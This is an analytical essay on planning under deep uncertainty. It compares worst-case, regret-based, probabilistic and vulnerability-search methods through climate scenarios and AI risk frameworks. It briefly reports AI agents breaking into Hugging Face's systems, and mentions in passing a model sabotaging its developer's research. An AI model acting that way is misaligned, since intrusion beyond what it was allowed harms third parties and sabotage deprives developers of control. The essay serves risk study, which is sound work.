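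Experts must judge what counts as credible. In early 2024 the UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, consulted outside specialists on the sea-level rise figures for Sizewell C, a nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast. In emails published by ONR (2024), one specialist called the revised figures reasonable and close to a high-end estimate of 2.3 m, but asked how they were derived. Another said a lower figure "seems about right", citing research that found a global rise of around 1.6 m by 2100 under RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario.

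The H++ figure dates from 2009, before much of the research on how ice sheets become unstable. *A New Framework to Explore High-End Sea Level Rise for the UK* (Weeks, Allison and colleagues, 2025) proposes a replacement in which the sea rises by more than 1 m by 2100 at every UK capital city and by more than 15 m by 2300. The severity of the worst case therefore depends heavily on how far ahead the planner looks. Weeks and colleagues would use the new scenario to screen decisions, then evaluate adaptation options against a wider library of storylines.

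There may also be no single worst case. *High-Impact Low-Likelihood Climate Scenarios for Risk Assessment in the UK* (Arnell, 2025) describes six extreme paths for the climate, including enhanced global warming. In another, changes in North Atlantic circulation cool the UK by up to 6°C, according to the National Centre for Atmospheric Science's summary, *Climate scientists explain what's the worst that could happen*. A railway built to withstand extreme heat could still fail under that cooling.

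### The dispute over RCP8.5

The Sizewell specialist relied on RCP8.5, which has since become the best-known example of a worst case that people misread. Published in 2011, the scenario describes a future in which coal use grows fivefold and annual carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100. Hausfather, Peters and Forster write in *On the death of RCP8.5* that its designers picked it from around the 90th percentile of the available scenarios without new climate policy. The designers meant it as a worst case, but many people later presented it as "business as usual", partly because the energy modellers who built it communicated badly with the climate scientists who used it.

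The percentile was also easy to misunderstand. As *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* explains, nobody had designed the underlying scenarios to be equally likely. A scenario's place in the top tenth of the collection therefore did not mean it had a 10% chance of happening.

Critics argued in 2017 that the world might not have enough recoverable coal for the RCP8.5 emissions scenario, and in 2020 Hausfather and Peters urged researchers to stop treating it as the most likely outcome. *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (Schwalm et al., 2020) defended the scenario. It found that total emissions to date were within 1% of the scenario's, and that RCP8.5 was also the best match until mid-century under current and stated policies. The paper concluded that "if RCP8.5 did not exist, we'd have to create it," as quoted in *'Worst-case'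 CO2 emissions scenario is best for assessing climate risk and impacts* (2020).

The two sides were partly arguing about different dates. A scenario can be a good guide until 2050 but far too high by 2100, and someone designing a drain to last 25 years only needs it to be accurate for those 25 years. But Schwalm and colleagues also considered the scenario's emissions in 2100 highly plausible, and the critics have largely won that argument.

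Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, designed the scenarios for the newest round of climate modelling. They judged the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, to be implausible given cheaper renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. Their top scenario, High, has emissions "as high as plausible", where plausible means having a non-negligible likelihood. They call this a subjective judgement, attach no probabilities to their scenarios and accept that the real future may fall outside the range. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, calculates that High leads to about 3.3°C of warming by 2100, compared with 4.7°C for SSP5-8.5.

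Very high warming remains possible because the climate may respond to emissions more strongly than expected. Hausfather's range for the High scenario extends to 4.4°C. A scenario that is extreme in one respect and average in every other is therefore milder than it looks. A stress scenario for AI would have this flaw if it combined very fast progress with evaluations that work perfectly.

### Worst-case reasoning about AI

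Anthropic recommends that developers past its research threshold be able to withstand the "strongest plausible" attackers. This is similar to designing a dam for the largest possible flood. Nobody can say how likely a particular government is to try to steal a model, but security engineers can describe what it could do if it tried. They still have to decide which attackers are plausible.

OpenAI applied worst-case reasoning to its upcoming model Astra in August 2026. Under the company's safety plan, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that after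 several days of tests, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

The "cannot rule out" standard reverses the usual burden of proof. OpenAI treated the lack of evidence that Astra was under the threshold as sufficient reason to act, without waiting for evidence that Astra was over it.

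Acting on the worst-case assumption about Astra was expensive and slowed development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. The company had also stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Not all of this delay came from the assumption about Astra, because the two-week pause followed an earlier incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

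On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was over the threshold. In tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to take control of the computer running it. OpenAI released the model two days later, 27 days after its first announcement (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The cautious assumption was correct, though it delayed the release by some weeks. One case can't show that such assumptions are usually worthwhile, and this threat was hardly remote, since early tests had already pointed to it.

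OpenAI did not apply a worst-case rule to the release itself. It judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, and OpenAI had further safeguards in case the model complied. Under a strict worst-case test, OpenAI would have assumed an attacker who could get past all of these safeguards.

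Holding the model back also had a worst case. OpenAI argued that models like Astra should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. If attackers had obtained an equally capable model elsewhere, a long delay could therefore have left defenders exposed. As in the railway example, the future that is worst for one plan may be tolerable for another.

Anthropic faced a similar lack of evidence in the same month because its tests for automated research were saturated, but Axios reported that it was not slowing development broadly. If Anthropic had asked whether it could rule out the danger, the weaker evidence would have been a reason to slow down.

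Some critics think developers' worst cases are not bad enough. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reviews five companies' plans dating from December 2023 to March 2025. They begin by contrasting AI with ordinary engineering, where the builders of a bridge know roughly how bad a failure could be, because even a deadly collapse will not kill a billion people. AI developers have no such limit, and some talk openly about human extinction.

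The plans nevertheless work from lists of foreseeable dangers. OpenAI's 2023 plan, for example, described testing a model that was the "worst known case". Collman and colleagues object that no such list can be complete. They add that abilities tend to improve together, so a model that crosses a listed threshold may well have crossed another that nobody thought of, and the safeguards for the first may not address the second. Evaluations could miss even the listed abilities, since they show only the least a model can do. A developer that goes ahead once it has dealt with its list is therefore assuming that all other dangers together pose an acceptable risk, a confidence that Collman and colleagues call unreasonable.

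Their point about lists is convincing, and it also applies to worst-case testing, because the worst future anyone can describe may not be the worst that can happen. Their remedy is less convincing. They want each developer to publish a numerical estimate of total risk, including unknown dangers, and to stop if the risk exceeds the benefits. They accept that the number may be a guess, but argue that publishing it at least gives others something to criticise. Anthropic has since published rough probabilities for some threats. But no data can support an estimate of dangers that nobody has imagined, and a developer that relied on one would again be basing its decision on probabilities.

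### The work done by "credible"

Maximin is supposed to help with the gravest risks, but it gives no guidance when the worst outcome is the same under every plan. Suppose human extinction is possible whatever a developer does, even if it stops work, because a rival might carry on. Maximin then ranks a plan that leaves a one-in-a-million chance of extinction equal to one that leaves a 50% chance, because it compares only their worst outcomes.

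A planner can break the tie by ruling out some scenarios as not credible, but that is a judgement about likelihood. Van Vuuren and colleagues made that judgement when they defined "plausible", and the National Academies' committee proposed making it openly by setting an annual probability as the cut-off. If the cut-off is 1 in 10,000 a year, a disaster slightly less likely than that would be ignored, even though one slightly more likely could determine the whole plan. A developer eager to release a model could also dismiss an inconvenient scenario as not credible, just as it could understate a probability.

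Worst-case planners can respond by limiting the conditions in a scenario instead of starting from the worst imaginable outcome. For example, a dangerous ability might arrive in half the expected time while a well-funded state tries to steal the model and the main evaluation misses the ability for three months. Only some plans would cope with this, so maximin can rank them. The people choosing the scenario only need to agree that it is likely enough to prepare for, which is easier than agreeing on a probability for every scenario. Reaching that agreement may still take some argument, as it did at Sizewell. The test would also leave out the dangers that Collman and colleagues worry about most, because nobody can describe them.

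Minimax regret breaks the tie differently. If every plan ends in extinction in some scenario, no choice would have done better, so every plan has zero regret there and the ranking depends on the other scenarios. Far-fetched scenarios remain a problem, however. If only one plan in ten would work in some bizarre disaster, the other nine have enormous regret in that scenario, and it dominates the comparison unless somebody rules it out as not credible.

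The ranking can also change when someone adds an option that nobody would choose. Suppose the developer in the earlier example could also abandon its product and spend the money on helping defenders, losing 60 in the quiet future and 20 in the hostile one. This plan's largest regret is 60, so it ranks last. But adding it lowers the best achievable loss in the hostile future from 40 to 20. That raises the largest regret to 20 for holding back and 25 for releasing, so holding back now ranks above releasing.

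McPhail and colleagues list a milder version of the rule that uses the 90th percentile of regret instead of the maximum, so that a few extreme scenarios can't determine the result. As with RCP8.5, however, that percentile is a share of the listed scenarios and not a probability, so anyone can change the result by adding more scenarios of one kind.

With a required safety margin, no one has to name a worst scenario. A regulator might require safeguards to be ready in half the time the developer expects to have, or treat a threshold as crossed once a model's score comes within a set distance of it. The EU Code already requires a margin but lets the developer decide how wide it is. The moisture step in dam design also works as a margin. The National Academies' committee rejected its scientific basis but called it a plausible engineering safety factor.

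A margin also gives some protection against dangers that nobody has listed, which partly answers Collman and colleagues. But it works only if those dangers resemble the listed ones. Extra time to finish security against thieves would help against a thief nobody had expected, but would do little against a model that sabotages its own developer's research.

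## The case for weighting scenarios by probability

Safety margins take resources, as does preparing for any scenario. If a regulator wants safeguards ready in half the expected time, the developer has to take engineers off other safety work, and it can't tell whether that is worthwhile without some idea of how likely the threat is to arrive early. A developer that can prepare properly for only five of fifty threats has to rank them. People who favour probabilities say that somebody's view of likelihood will shape that ranking whether or not anyone writes it down.

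They also point out that threats left out of the scenarios get no staff and no safeguards, just as they would if their probability were zero, though few people would defend an estimate of zero if asked. A written estimate of 1 in 200 is much easier to challenge with better evidence than a decision not to mention a threat at all.

Climate research offers some evidence that people assume probabilities when none are given. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, observe that when researchers publish scenarios without likelihoods, users sometimes pick a few or treat them all as equally likely. If users treat 40 scenarios as equally likely, each gets a probability of 2.5%, so a scenario that its designers split into two of those 40 gets 5% in total.

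### Expected loss

The expected loss of a plan is its average loss across the scenarios, weighted by their probabilities, much as Anthropic weights harms when it ranks threats. If L(x, s) is the loss under plan x in scenario s, and the probabilities p add up to one, then:

expected loss of x = p₁L(x, s₁) + p₂L(x, s₂) + p₃L(x, s₃) + …

Take the earlier choice between releasing a model with strong hacking skills and holding it back. Holding back loses $10 billion in a quiet future and $40 billion in a hostile one, and releasing loses nothing or $45 billion. If p is the probability of the hostile future, the expected losses in billions are:

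- hold back: 10(1 − p) + 40p = 10 + 30p
- release: 45p

A planner who minimises expected loss would release the model if the hostile future had a 50% chance, since the expected loss would be 22.5 for release and 25 for holding back. At 80%, the planner would hold it back, with an expected loss of 34 rather than 36. The two options have equal expected losses when the probability of the hostile future is two-thirds. Maximin favoured holding back and minimax regret favoured release, whatever the probability.

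Expected loss also distinguishes between plans that maximin ranks equally, such as one that leaves a one-in-a-million chance of extinction and one that leaves a 50% chance. But any error in the probability assigned to a catastrophe directly affects the expected loss, as it does with Anthropic's estimates for biological weapons.

### Sets of probabilities

Few planners could defend a single value of p. They can instead work with a set of probability distributions, which contains every assignment of probabilities that they consider reasonable. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for choosing a plan with such a set: judge each plan by its worst expected value over the set. In terms of losses, where P is the set:

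score of x = the largest value of [p₁L(x, s₁) + p₂L(x, s₂) + …] for any p in P

The planner then picks the plan with the lowest score. Suppose the developer's advisers put the chance of the hostile future between 30% and 60%. The worst expected loss is 28 for holding back and 27 for releasing, so the developer releases. If another adviser puts the chance at 80%, the worst expected loss rises to 34 for holding back and 36 for releasing, so the developer holds back.

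The rule is the same as minimising expected loss when the set contains only one distribution, and the same as maximin when it contains every possible distribution. The planner therefore becomes more cautious as the evidence gets weaker, which seems right.

The rule also explains the choices people make with Ellsberg's urns. If someone thinks the unknown urn holds anywhere from 40 to 60 red balls out of 100, their worst chance of winning with it is 40%, whichever colour they bet on. The known urn gives them a 50% chance, so they can consistently prefer it both times.

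Its weakness is that the least favourable distribution determines each plan's score. In the example, one pessimistic adviser changed the decision, and the planner would have to decide whether to take that adviser seriously. Planners would therefore still have to argue about what is credible, though about probabilities rather than futures.

Some comparisons avoid this problem because one plan does better under every distribution of a certain kind. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic et al., 2004) gives an example about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. One policy might beat another under any distribution that puts more weight on sensitivities above 3.5°C than below. People could accept that conclusion while disagreeing about every individual probability.

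### Break-even probability

Planners can also turn the question round and ask how likely a scenario would have to be for a safeguard to pay for itself. If the safeguard costs C and cuts a loss of L by a fraction r, the break-even probability is:

p* = C ÷ (r × L)

Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and would cut a scenario's $1 trillion loss by 10%. It saves $100 billion if the scenario happens, so it pays for itself if the probability exceeds 1 in 1,000. Planners need only judge whether the probability is above that threshold. A planner who puts it at 1 in 20 and one who puts it at 1 in 500 should both buy the safeguard.

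The method is less helpful when the estimates fall on both sides of the line, as Anthropic's range for new biological weapons does here (1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade). But even that range would be enough to settle many decisions. Suppose such an attack would cost $1 trillion and a safeguard would cut the expected loss by 10% for a decade. The safeguard would be worth buying for less than $5 million even on the lowest estimate, and not worth buying for more than $2 billion even on the highest. Anthropic would need a better estimate only for safeguards priced in between.

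The other inputs need as much scrutiny as the probability. If the safeguard cuts the loss by 1% instead of 10%, the break-even probability rises to 1 in 100. If a safeguard helps in several scenarios, a calculation based on only one of them understates its value.

Lempert and colleagues chart how likely drastic climate damage and high climate variability would each have to be before a policymaker should switch from a proposed strategy to a different one.

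### The 2001 dispute over emissions scenarios

Climate scientists argued publicly about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions from six modelling teams and called them "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence".

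The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* the following May. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), he argued that the first step in combating global warming was to assess how likely it was. Two months later, Arnulf Grubler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had led the work on the 40 scenarios, rejected this in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes and "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur".

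The IPCC (2007) later summarised both positions. Some researchers thought experts should supply the weights, since decision-makers would otherwise invent their own without using techniques for controlling known biases. Others thought that under deep uncertainty, experts' probabilities might misrepresent how little anyone knew.

Nakicenovic and Lempert set out the second view more fully in 2004. They accepted probability distributions for many physical quantities, such as climate sensitivity, which researchers can estimate from temperature records. They found such distributions less convincing for population, technology and the economy, because these influence one another and the forces behind them may change over a century. Emissions also depend on what governments decide after reading the forecast. AI developers face the same difficulty, since the chance of a dangerous release depends partly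 on their own plans.

Analysts who refuse to give probabilities still rely on personal judgement. The IPCC's *Building Experience with Subjective Methods In a "Science for Policy" Assessment* notes that some methods depend less on subjective probabilities than others, but virtually all require subjective judgements somewhere. Lempert and colleagues concede this about their own approach, in which analysts choose the models and the range of inputs.

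Climate researchers have only partly adopted probabilities. In its 2007 assessment, the IPCC reported that probabilistic descriptions of future social, economic and climate conditions were increasingly available, and that researchers were more often estimating the chance of crossing specified thresholds of impact. Designers of emissions scenarios have mostly resisted assigning probabilities, and the 2026 set from Van Vuuren and colleagues still has none.

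Other researchers have tried to estimate how likely emissions scenarios are. Ho and colleagues, including Van Vuuren, collected experts' probabilities for them. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* compares the scenarios with thousands of possible futures generated by energy and economic models, and finds SSP5-8.5 unlikely in the second half of the century.

The misreading of RCP8.5 supports Schneider's argument, because the scenario's designers had published no probability that might have prevented the mistake. An official probability from 2001 might have been badly wrong, since it would have had to anticipate cheap renewable energy and two decades of climate policy, but it would at least have given critics a number to correct.

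### SaferAI's risk models

SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, wants AI developers to estimate probabilities as nuclear engineers do. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that developers need both scenarios and estimates, because scenarios alone cannot support real trade-offs and estimates alone leave gaps. They would keep worst-case rules. All five industries they surveyed, including aviation and finance, combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for the wider range of risks.

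*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out SaferAI's method in six steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

Analysts first choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack, which gives about 560 combinations for cyber risk. They favour attacks that have been common in the past, and drop combinations that are unrealistic, that duplicate others or that AI would hardly affect. The cyber study ended up with nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The discarded combinations add nothing to the estimated risk, so the method doesn't fully avoid treating omitted scenarios as impossible.

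Next, the analysts lay out the causal pathway from attack to harm. In one of the nine scenarios, a criminal group breaks into a small business through software exposed to the internet. It then copies and encrypts the firm's data and demands a ransom. The expected annual loss is:

attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

An attack succeeds only if the attackers complete every step, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, such as gaining access and moving through a network. Experts estimate the chance of completing each step, given that the attackers completed the one before. If an attack had five steps and each had a 60% chance, it would succeed about 8% of the time. If AI raised each chance to 70%, the attack would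 succeed about 17% of the time. Small errors in the estimates compound in the same way.

The third step is to estimate the loss without AI, using incident reports, police data and figures from security companies. The fourth is to choose benchmarks that indicate how much an AI model could help. The cyber study used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

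Experts then estimate how AI would change each factor in the formula. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists for the ransomware scenario, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor, they considered five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty and estimated the factor's value if each task were the hardest an AI model could solve. Each expert therefore made 50 estimates across the ten factors. Every estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts discussed their answers in a workshop and then estimated again.

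In the last step, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times to build a distribution of annual losses. Analysts can use the distribution to make claims such as "there is a 90% chance that annual damage will exceed $1 billion".

An invented example shows how the formula works. Suppose that without AI, 50 groups each make 40 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If AI raises these figures to 60 groups, 60 attempts, 8% and $1.2 million, no factor rises by more than 60%, but the expected loss more than triples, to about $346 million.

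In the real models, AI of October 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. The risk was higher still for a hypothetical AI model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. OpenAI's Astra is probably closer to that hypothetical model than to the AI of October 2025.

The risk appeared to fall in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, partly because of a flaw in the estimates. The human experts worked only on small-business ransomware, so SaferAI used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts for the other scenarios. The model sometimes gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the no-AI baseline. This removed the extreme values that had raised the baseline average, so the expected loss went down.

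On the one scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Some of the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times as high as the AI model's.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, but think the figures can help with comparisons, such as judging which risks deserve priority. Even the comparisons need care, because a quirk in the ranges can turn an increase into a decrease. The models also leave out any new defences and assume that attackers can make full use of the AI's abilities.

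### Dark Speculation

SaferAI's method is not designed for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from that problem and divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined, and those known only to God. Nobody can assign a probability to an event in the third group, so the paper proposes a permanent process for moving events into the second.

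The precedent cited is American terrorism insurance. For its 2024 data collection, the federal Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb had spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The description gave the amount of explosive, the wind direction and the neighbourhoods affected. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers, although no such attack had ever happened.

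Carpenter and colleagues would do the same for AI. In their example, a terrorist uses an AI model to help design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars, in which 5,000 people travel before the system shuts down. The procedure has six steps:

1. An agency writes a detailed narrative of a catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the specialists who price insurance risks, estimates its probability and the losses it would cause.
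3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for catastrophes that have really occurred.
4. The agency combines all the estimates into a revised figure for the total risk.
5. It publishes the narrative and the figures.
6. It writes a new narrative, and the process repeats.

The underlying mathematics comes from insurance. If a type of catastrophe happens λ times a year on average and costs ξ each time, its expected annual loss is λ × ξ. An analyst who never speculates might still notice an imagined risk with probability π, and so on average underestimates the annual loss by:

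(1 − π) × λ × ξ

Suppose underwriters expect a catastrophe once in 500 years, at a cost of $50 billion. The expected loss is $100 million a year. An analyst with a 30% chance of noticing the risk would miss $70 million of that on average. This calculation gives a dollar value for leaving a scenario out, provided that the underwriters' estimates are sound.

Carpenter and colleagues want the two groups to be independent because a frightening story can make people overestimate its probability. A writer who has worked out every detail of a disaster is poorly placed to judge how likely it is. Separate underwriters can read the story sceptically and conclude that its probability is close to zero. Without that check, one alarming story could raise the estimated risk enough for a regulator to ban or delay a technology needlessly.

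In the model, this works only if underwriters become more sceptical as narratives become more extreme, which is an assumption. If the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, an analyst who never speculates may do better. False alarms are also more likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute a bad one.

The terrorism precedent is also weaker than it looks. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers had to estimate what the attack would cost them, but not how likely it was. For AI, underwriters would have to estimate both, and they have much less experience with the probability. They would also have to decide which class of events to price. An attack at one street corner on one morning has almost no chance of happening exactly as described, so the useful probability is that of all similar attacks, and underwriters could define that class very differently.

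### False authority

The main objection to all of these methods is that a number looks more reliable than the guess behind it. Lempert and colleagues call this the "fallacy of misplaced concreteness", a phrase they borrow from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead. Decision-makers tend to treat any probability distribution as a true measure of what will happen. They may also trust the expert figures that suit their own values and priorities, and analysts may concentrate on the parts of a problem they can measure most precisely.

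One reply is to give ranges, as SaferAI does, but ranges help only if experts know how uncertain they are. In the ransomware study, experts should have given wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation between width and distance averaged only 0.38, and for one expert it was 0.08. The expected loss calculated from the humans' estimates was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results, because a few extreme values pulled up the average. That average alone would have been a poor guide to the typical outcome.

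Analysts can also run sensitivity tests, changing one input at a time to see whether the decision changes. A break-even calculation is a simple example. These tests can show where more research would help. In the cyber models, however, all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so better data on any one of them would not have narrowed the results much.

Recording the reasoning behind each probability may be the best protection against bad estimates. SaferAI's experts had to explain their estimates, so a critic can find the exact step they disagree with. To test whether reviewers would notice bad numbers, Murray and colleagues gave one cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and a field with a lot of historical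 data.

Numerical predictions are also easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from an attack by ten and annual damage doesn't rise, its builders have to explain why. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute, as is a label such as "moderate", which the EU Code accepts. But this advantage depends on having annual figures to check. They exist for ransomware, whereas a developer could wait decades for evidence on a catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year.

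Lempert and colleagues would still use probabilities, but only after finding the few conditions in which a plan does badly. Experts would then have to estimate the likelihood of only those conditions.

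## The case for searching for the conditions in which a plan fails

Two people who disagree about when AI will be able to coach a weapon-maker can still agree that a safety plan would fail if that ability arrived before the safeguards did. One might put the chance of that at 2% and the other at 40%, but whether the plan would fail under those conditions depends on how the plan works, not on how likely the conditions are. People who favour a vulnerability search start from this kind of agreement. They postpone the argument about likelihood until they know which conditions matter, and by then there is often less to argue about.

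A search can also show planners what to repair. A developer that knows only that its plan has a 3% chance of failing doesn't know what to change. If it knows that the plan fails when the safeguards are more than a month late and the evaluations miss the ability for more than a month, it can work on either problem. A test against a single worst case is less informative, because a plan that fails in an extreme future may also fail in many milder ones, and the test won't show which.

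Mengesha extends the argument to groups of organisations. Companies and governments that can't agree on the probability of a disaster can still tell one another what they would do if it seemed to be coming. In laboratory games about climate change, cooperation collapses when players don't know where the catastrophic threshold lies, even if they all want to cooperate. Mengesha thinks this happens because each player is unsure how the others will respond and expects them to hold back. Sharing their plans in advance would reduce that doubt.

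### Robust Decision Making

The best-known form of vulnerability search is Robust Decision Making, which grew out of an argument at RAND about war games. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged the builders of its combat simulations to predict how the war would go. The builders declined, saying that their models were meant to provide insight. The sceptics wondered how useful insight could be if it came from a model whose predictions nobody trusted. RAND's researchers later decided that predictive accuracy was the wrong test. The British had to choose which forces to send, and even a model that predicted poorly might have helped them if analysts had run it many times under different assumptions.

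Analysts begin by listing the uncertainties, the possible plans and the measures of success (Torres Lahoz, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025, *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning*). They also specify how actions and conditions affect results, usually with a simulation.

An invented example shows what comes next. Suppose a dangerous ability arrives in a months, the safeguards against it will be ready in b months, and the evaluations miss the ability for m months after it arrives. The developer sells each new model immediately unless an evaluation raises the alarm, and withdraws a dangerous model as soon as it notices the problem. The measure is exposure, the number of months for which the public can use the ability without safeguards:

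exposure = the smaller of m and b − a (or zero if the safeguards are ready first)

If the ability arrives in 8 months, the safeguards take 12 and the evaluations miss it for 3, the exposure is 3 months.

The analysts then choose a range for each uncertainty. Here the ability might arrive in 7 to 23 months, the safeguards might take 9 to 15, and the evaluations might miss the ability for anything up to 5. A computer draws 1,000 combinations and calculates the exposure in each. Analysts commonly use Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each range into as many equal slices as there are runs and draws one value from every slice, so that no part of a range goes untested. (Spreading the runs evenly is itself a choice, and not obviously a neutral one.)

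Next they mark the runs that fail, which is about 200 of the 1,000 if the pass mark is one month of exposure. Every failure combines late safeguards with a missed evaluation. An early arrival does little harm if the evaluations catch it at once, and a missed evaluation does no harm if the safeguards are already working. An analyst would never see a failure by starting from a future in which the ability arrives in 15 months and the evaluations work perfectly, then changing one input at a time.

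Once the analysts know which conditions the failures share, they revise the plan and test it again. Starting work on the safeguards three months earlier would cut the failures from about 200 to about 67. A monthly independent check would prevent every failure if it always caught the ability. The analysts can then add new futures designed to break the revised plan. They stop when the remaining failures seem tolerable or would cost too much to prevent.

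This procedure depends on people agreeing about what counts as failure, and under deep uncertainty they may not. In the example, about 310 runs fail if the public will accept no exposure, and about 110 fail if it will accept two months. Analysts can report results for several pass marks, and a repair that works for all of them should be easy to agree on. If no such repair exists, the two sides will be arguing about how much exposure is acceptable instead of about probability. That is probably an improvement, since it is the decision they have to make, but they may be no closer to agreement.

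### How the Patient Rule Induction Method finds a box

With three inputs and a simple formula, it is easy to see why the plan fails. Real studies may have dozens of inputs and a simulation too complicated to read, so analysts use an algorithm, usually the Patient Rule Induction Method, to find what the failures have in common. This method finds a "box", a set of limits on a few of the inputs, such as "arrival in under 10 months and a missed evaluation of over 1 month". A good box contains mostly failures, and its limits describe the stress scenario.

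*Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov, 2019) describes the algorithm, which starts with a box that contains every run. For each input, it tries cutting off a small share of the runs with the lowest values, or the same share with the highest, so three inputs give six possible cuts. It keeps the cut that leaves the highest proportion of failures in the box, then repeats the process on the remaining runs.

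Suppose each cut removes 5% of the remaining runs. In the AI example, the 50 runs with the latest arrivals contain no failures, so removing them raises the proportion of failures from 20% to about 21%. The 50 runs with the fastest safeguards contain about three failures, so removing those would raise the proportion slightly less. After 33 cuts, roughly 180 runs are left. The method is called "patient" because each cut is small, which limits the damage from any one bad cut. A second stage can expand the box again wherever that doesn't lower the proportion of failures.

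Analysts judge a box mainly by two numbers. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the box, and density is the share of runs inside the box that are failures. Say that 200 of 1,000 runs fail, and that a box holds 180 runs, of which 150 fail. Then:

coverage = 150 ÷ 200 = 75%

density = 150 ÷ 180 = 83%

A box with low coverage misses many of the plan's failures, and one with low density includes many conditions that the plan would survive. Machine learning researchers call these two measures recall and precision.

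In the AI example, a box with almost exactly these numbers contains the runs in which the ability arrives within 10.6 months and the evaluations miss it for more than one month. Lowering the first limit to 9 months raises the density to about 96% but reduces coverage to 48%. Analysts usually face this trade-off, and they must also weigh interpretability. Torres Lahoz and colleagues measure interpretability by the number of limits that define the box, since people can remember and discuss a scenario with two conditions more easily than one with nine. The algorithm produces a series of boxes, each inside the last, and a person chooses among them, so two analysts could derive different stress scenarios from the same runs.

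The example also shows why a box is seldom perfect. Whether the safeguards are late depends on the gap between b and a, but a box can only limit each of them separately, so 30 runs inside the box pass and 50 outside it fail. To fix this, an analyst would have to notice the problem and add the gap as a separate input. A box with a gap of more than one month and a missed evaluation of more than one month would then capture every failure and nothing else.

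Analysts sometimes use decision trees instead, which divide all the runs into separate regions. According to Torres Lahoz and colleagues, trees often achieve better coverage and density but may need too many regions for people to understand.

A more serious problem is that the algorithm can produce largely random boxes when there are few runs. Each cut depends on an estimate of how many failures a thin slice contains. If the slice has n runs and the true share of failures is μ, the typical error in that estimate is:

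√(μ(1 − μ) ÷ n)

With 1,000 runs, a 5% slice holds 50. If the true failure rate in that slice is 20%, the estimate will typically be off by about 6 percentage points. With 200 runs, the slice holds 10 and the error grows to about 13 points, so the algorithm may well cut the wrong side. Spreading the samples evenly reduces the error somewhat.

Arzamasov suggests training a second, faster model to imitate the simulation, then using it to label many new points for the algorithm. In tests on an electricity grid model and 32 mathematical functions, this reduced the number of simulation runs needed by 75% on average. But the new labels are predictions, so any systematic mistake the second model makes will carry over to the box.

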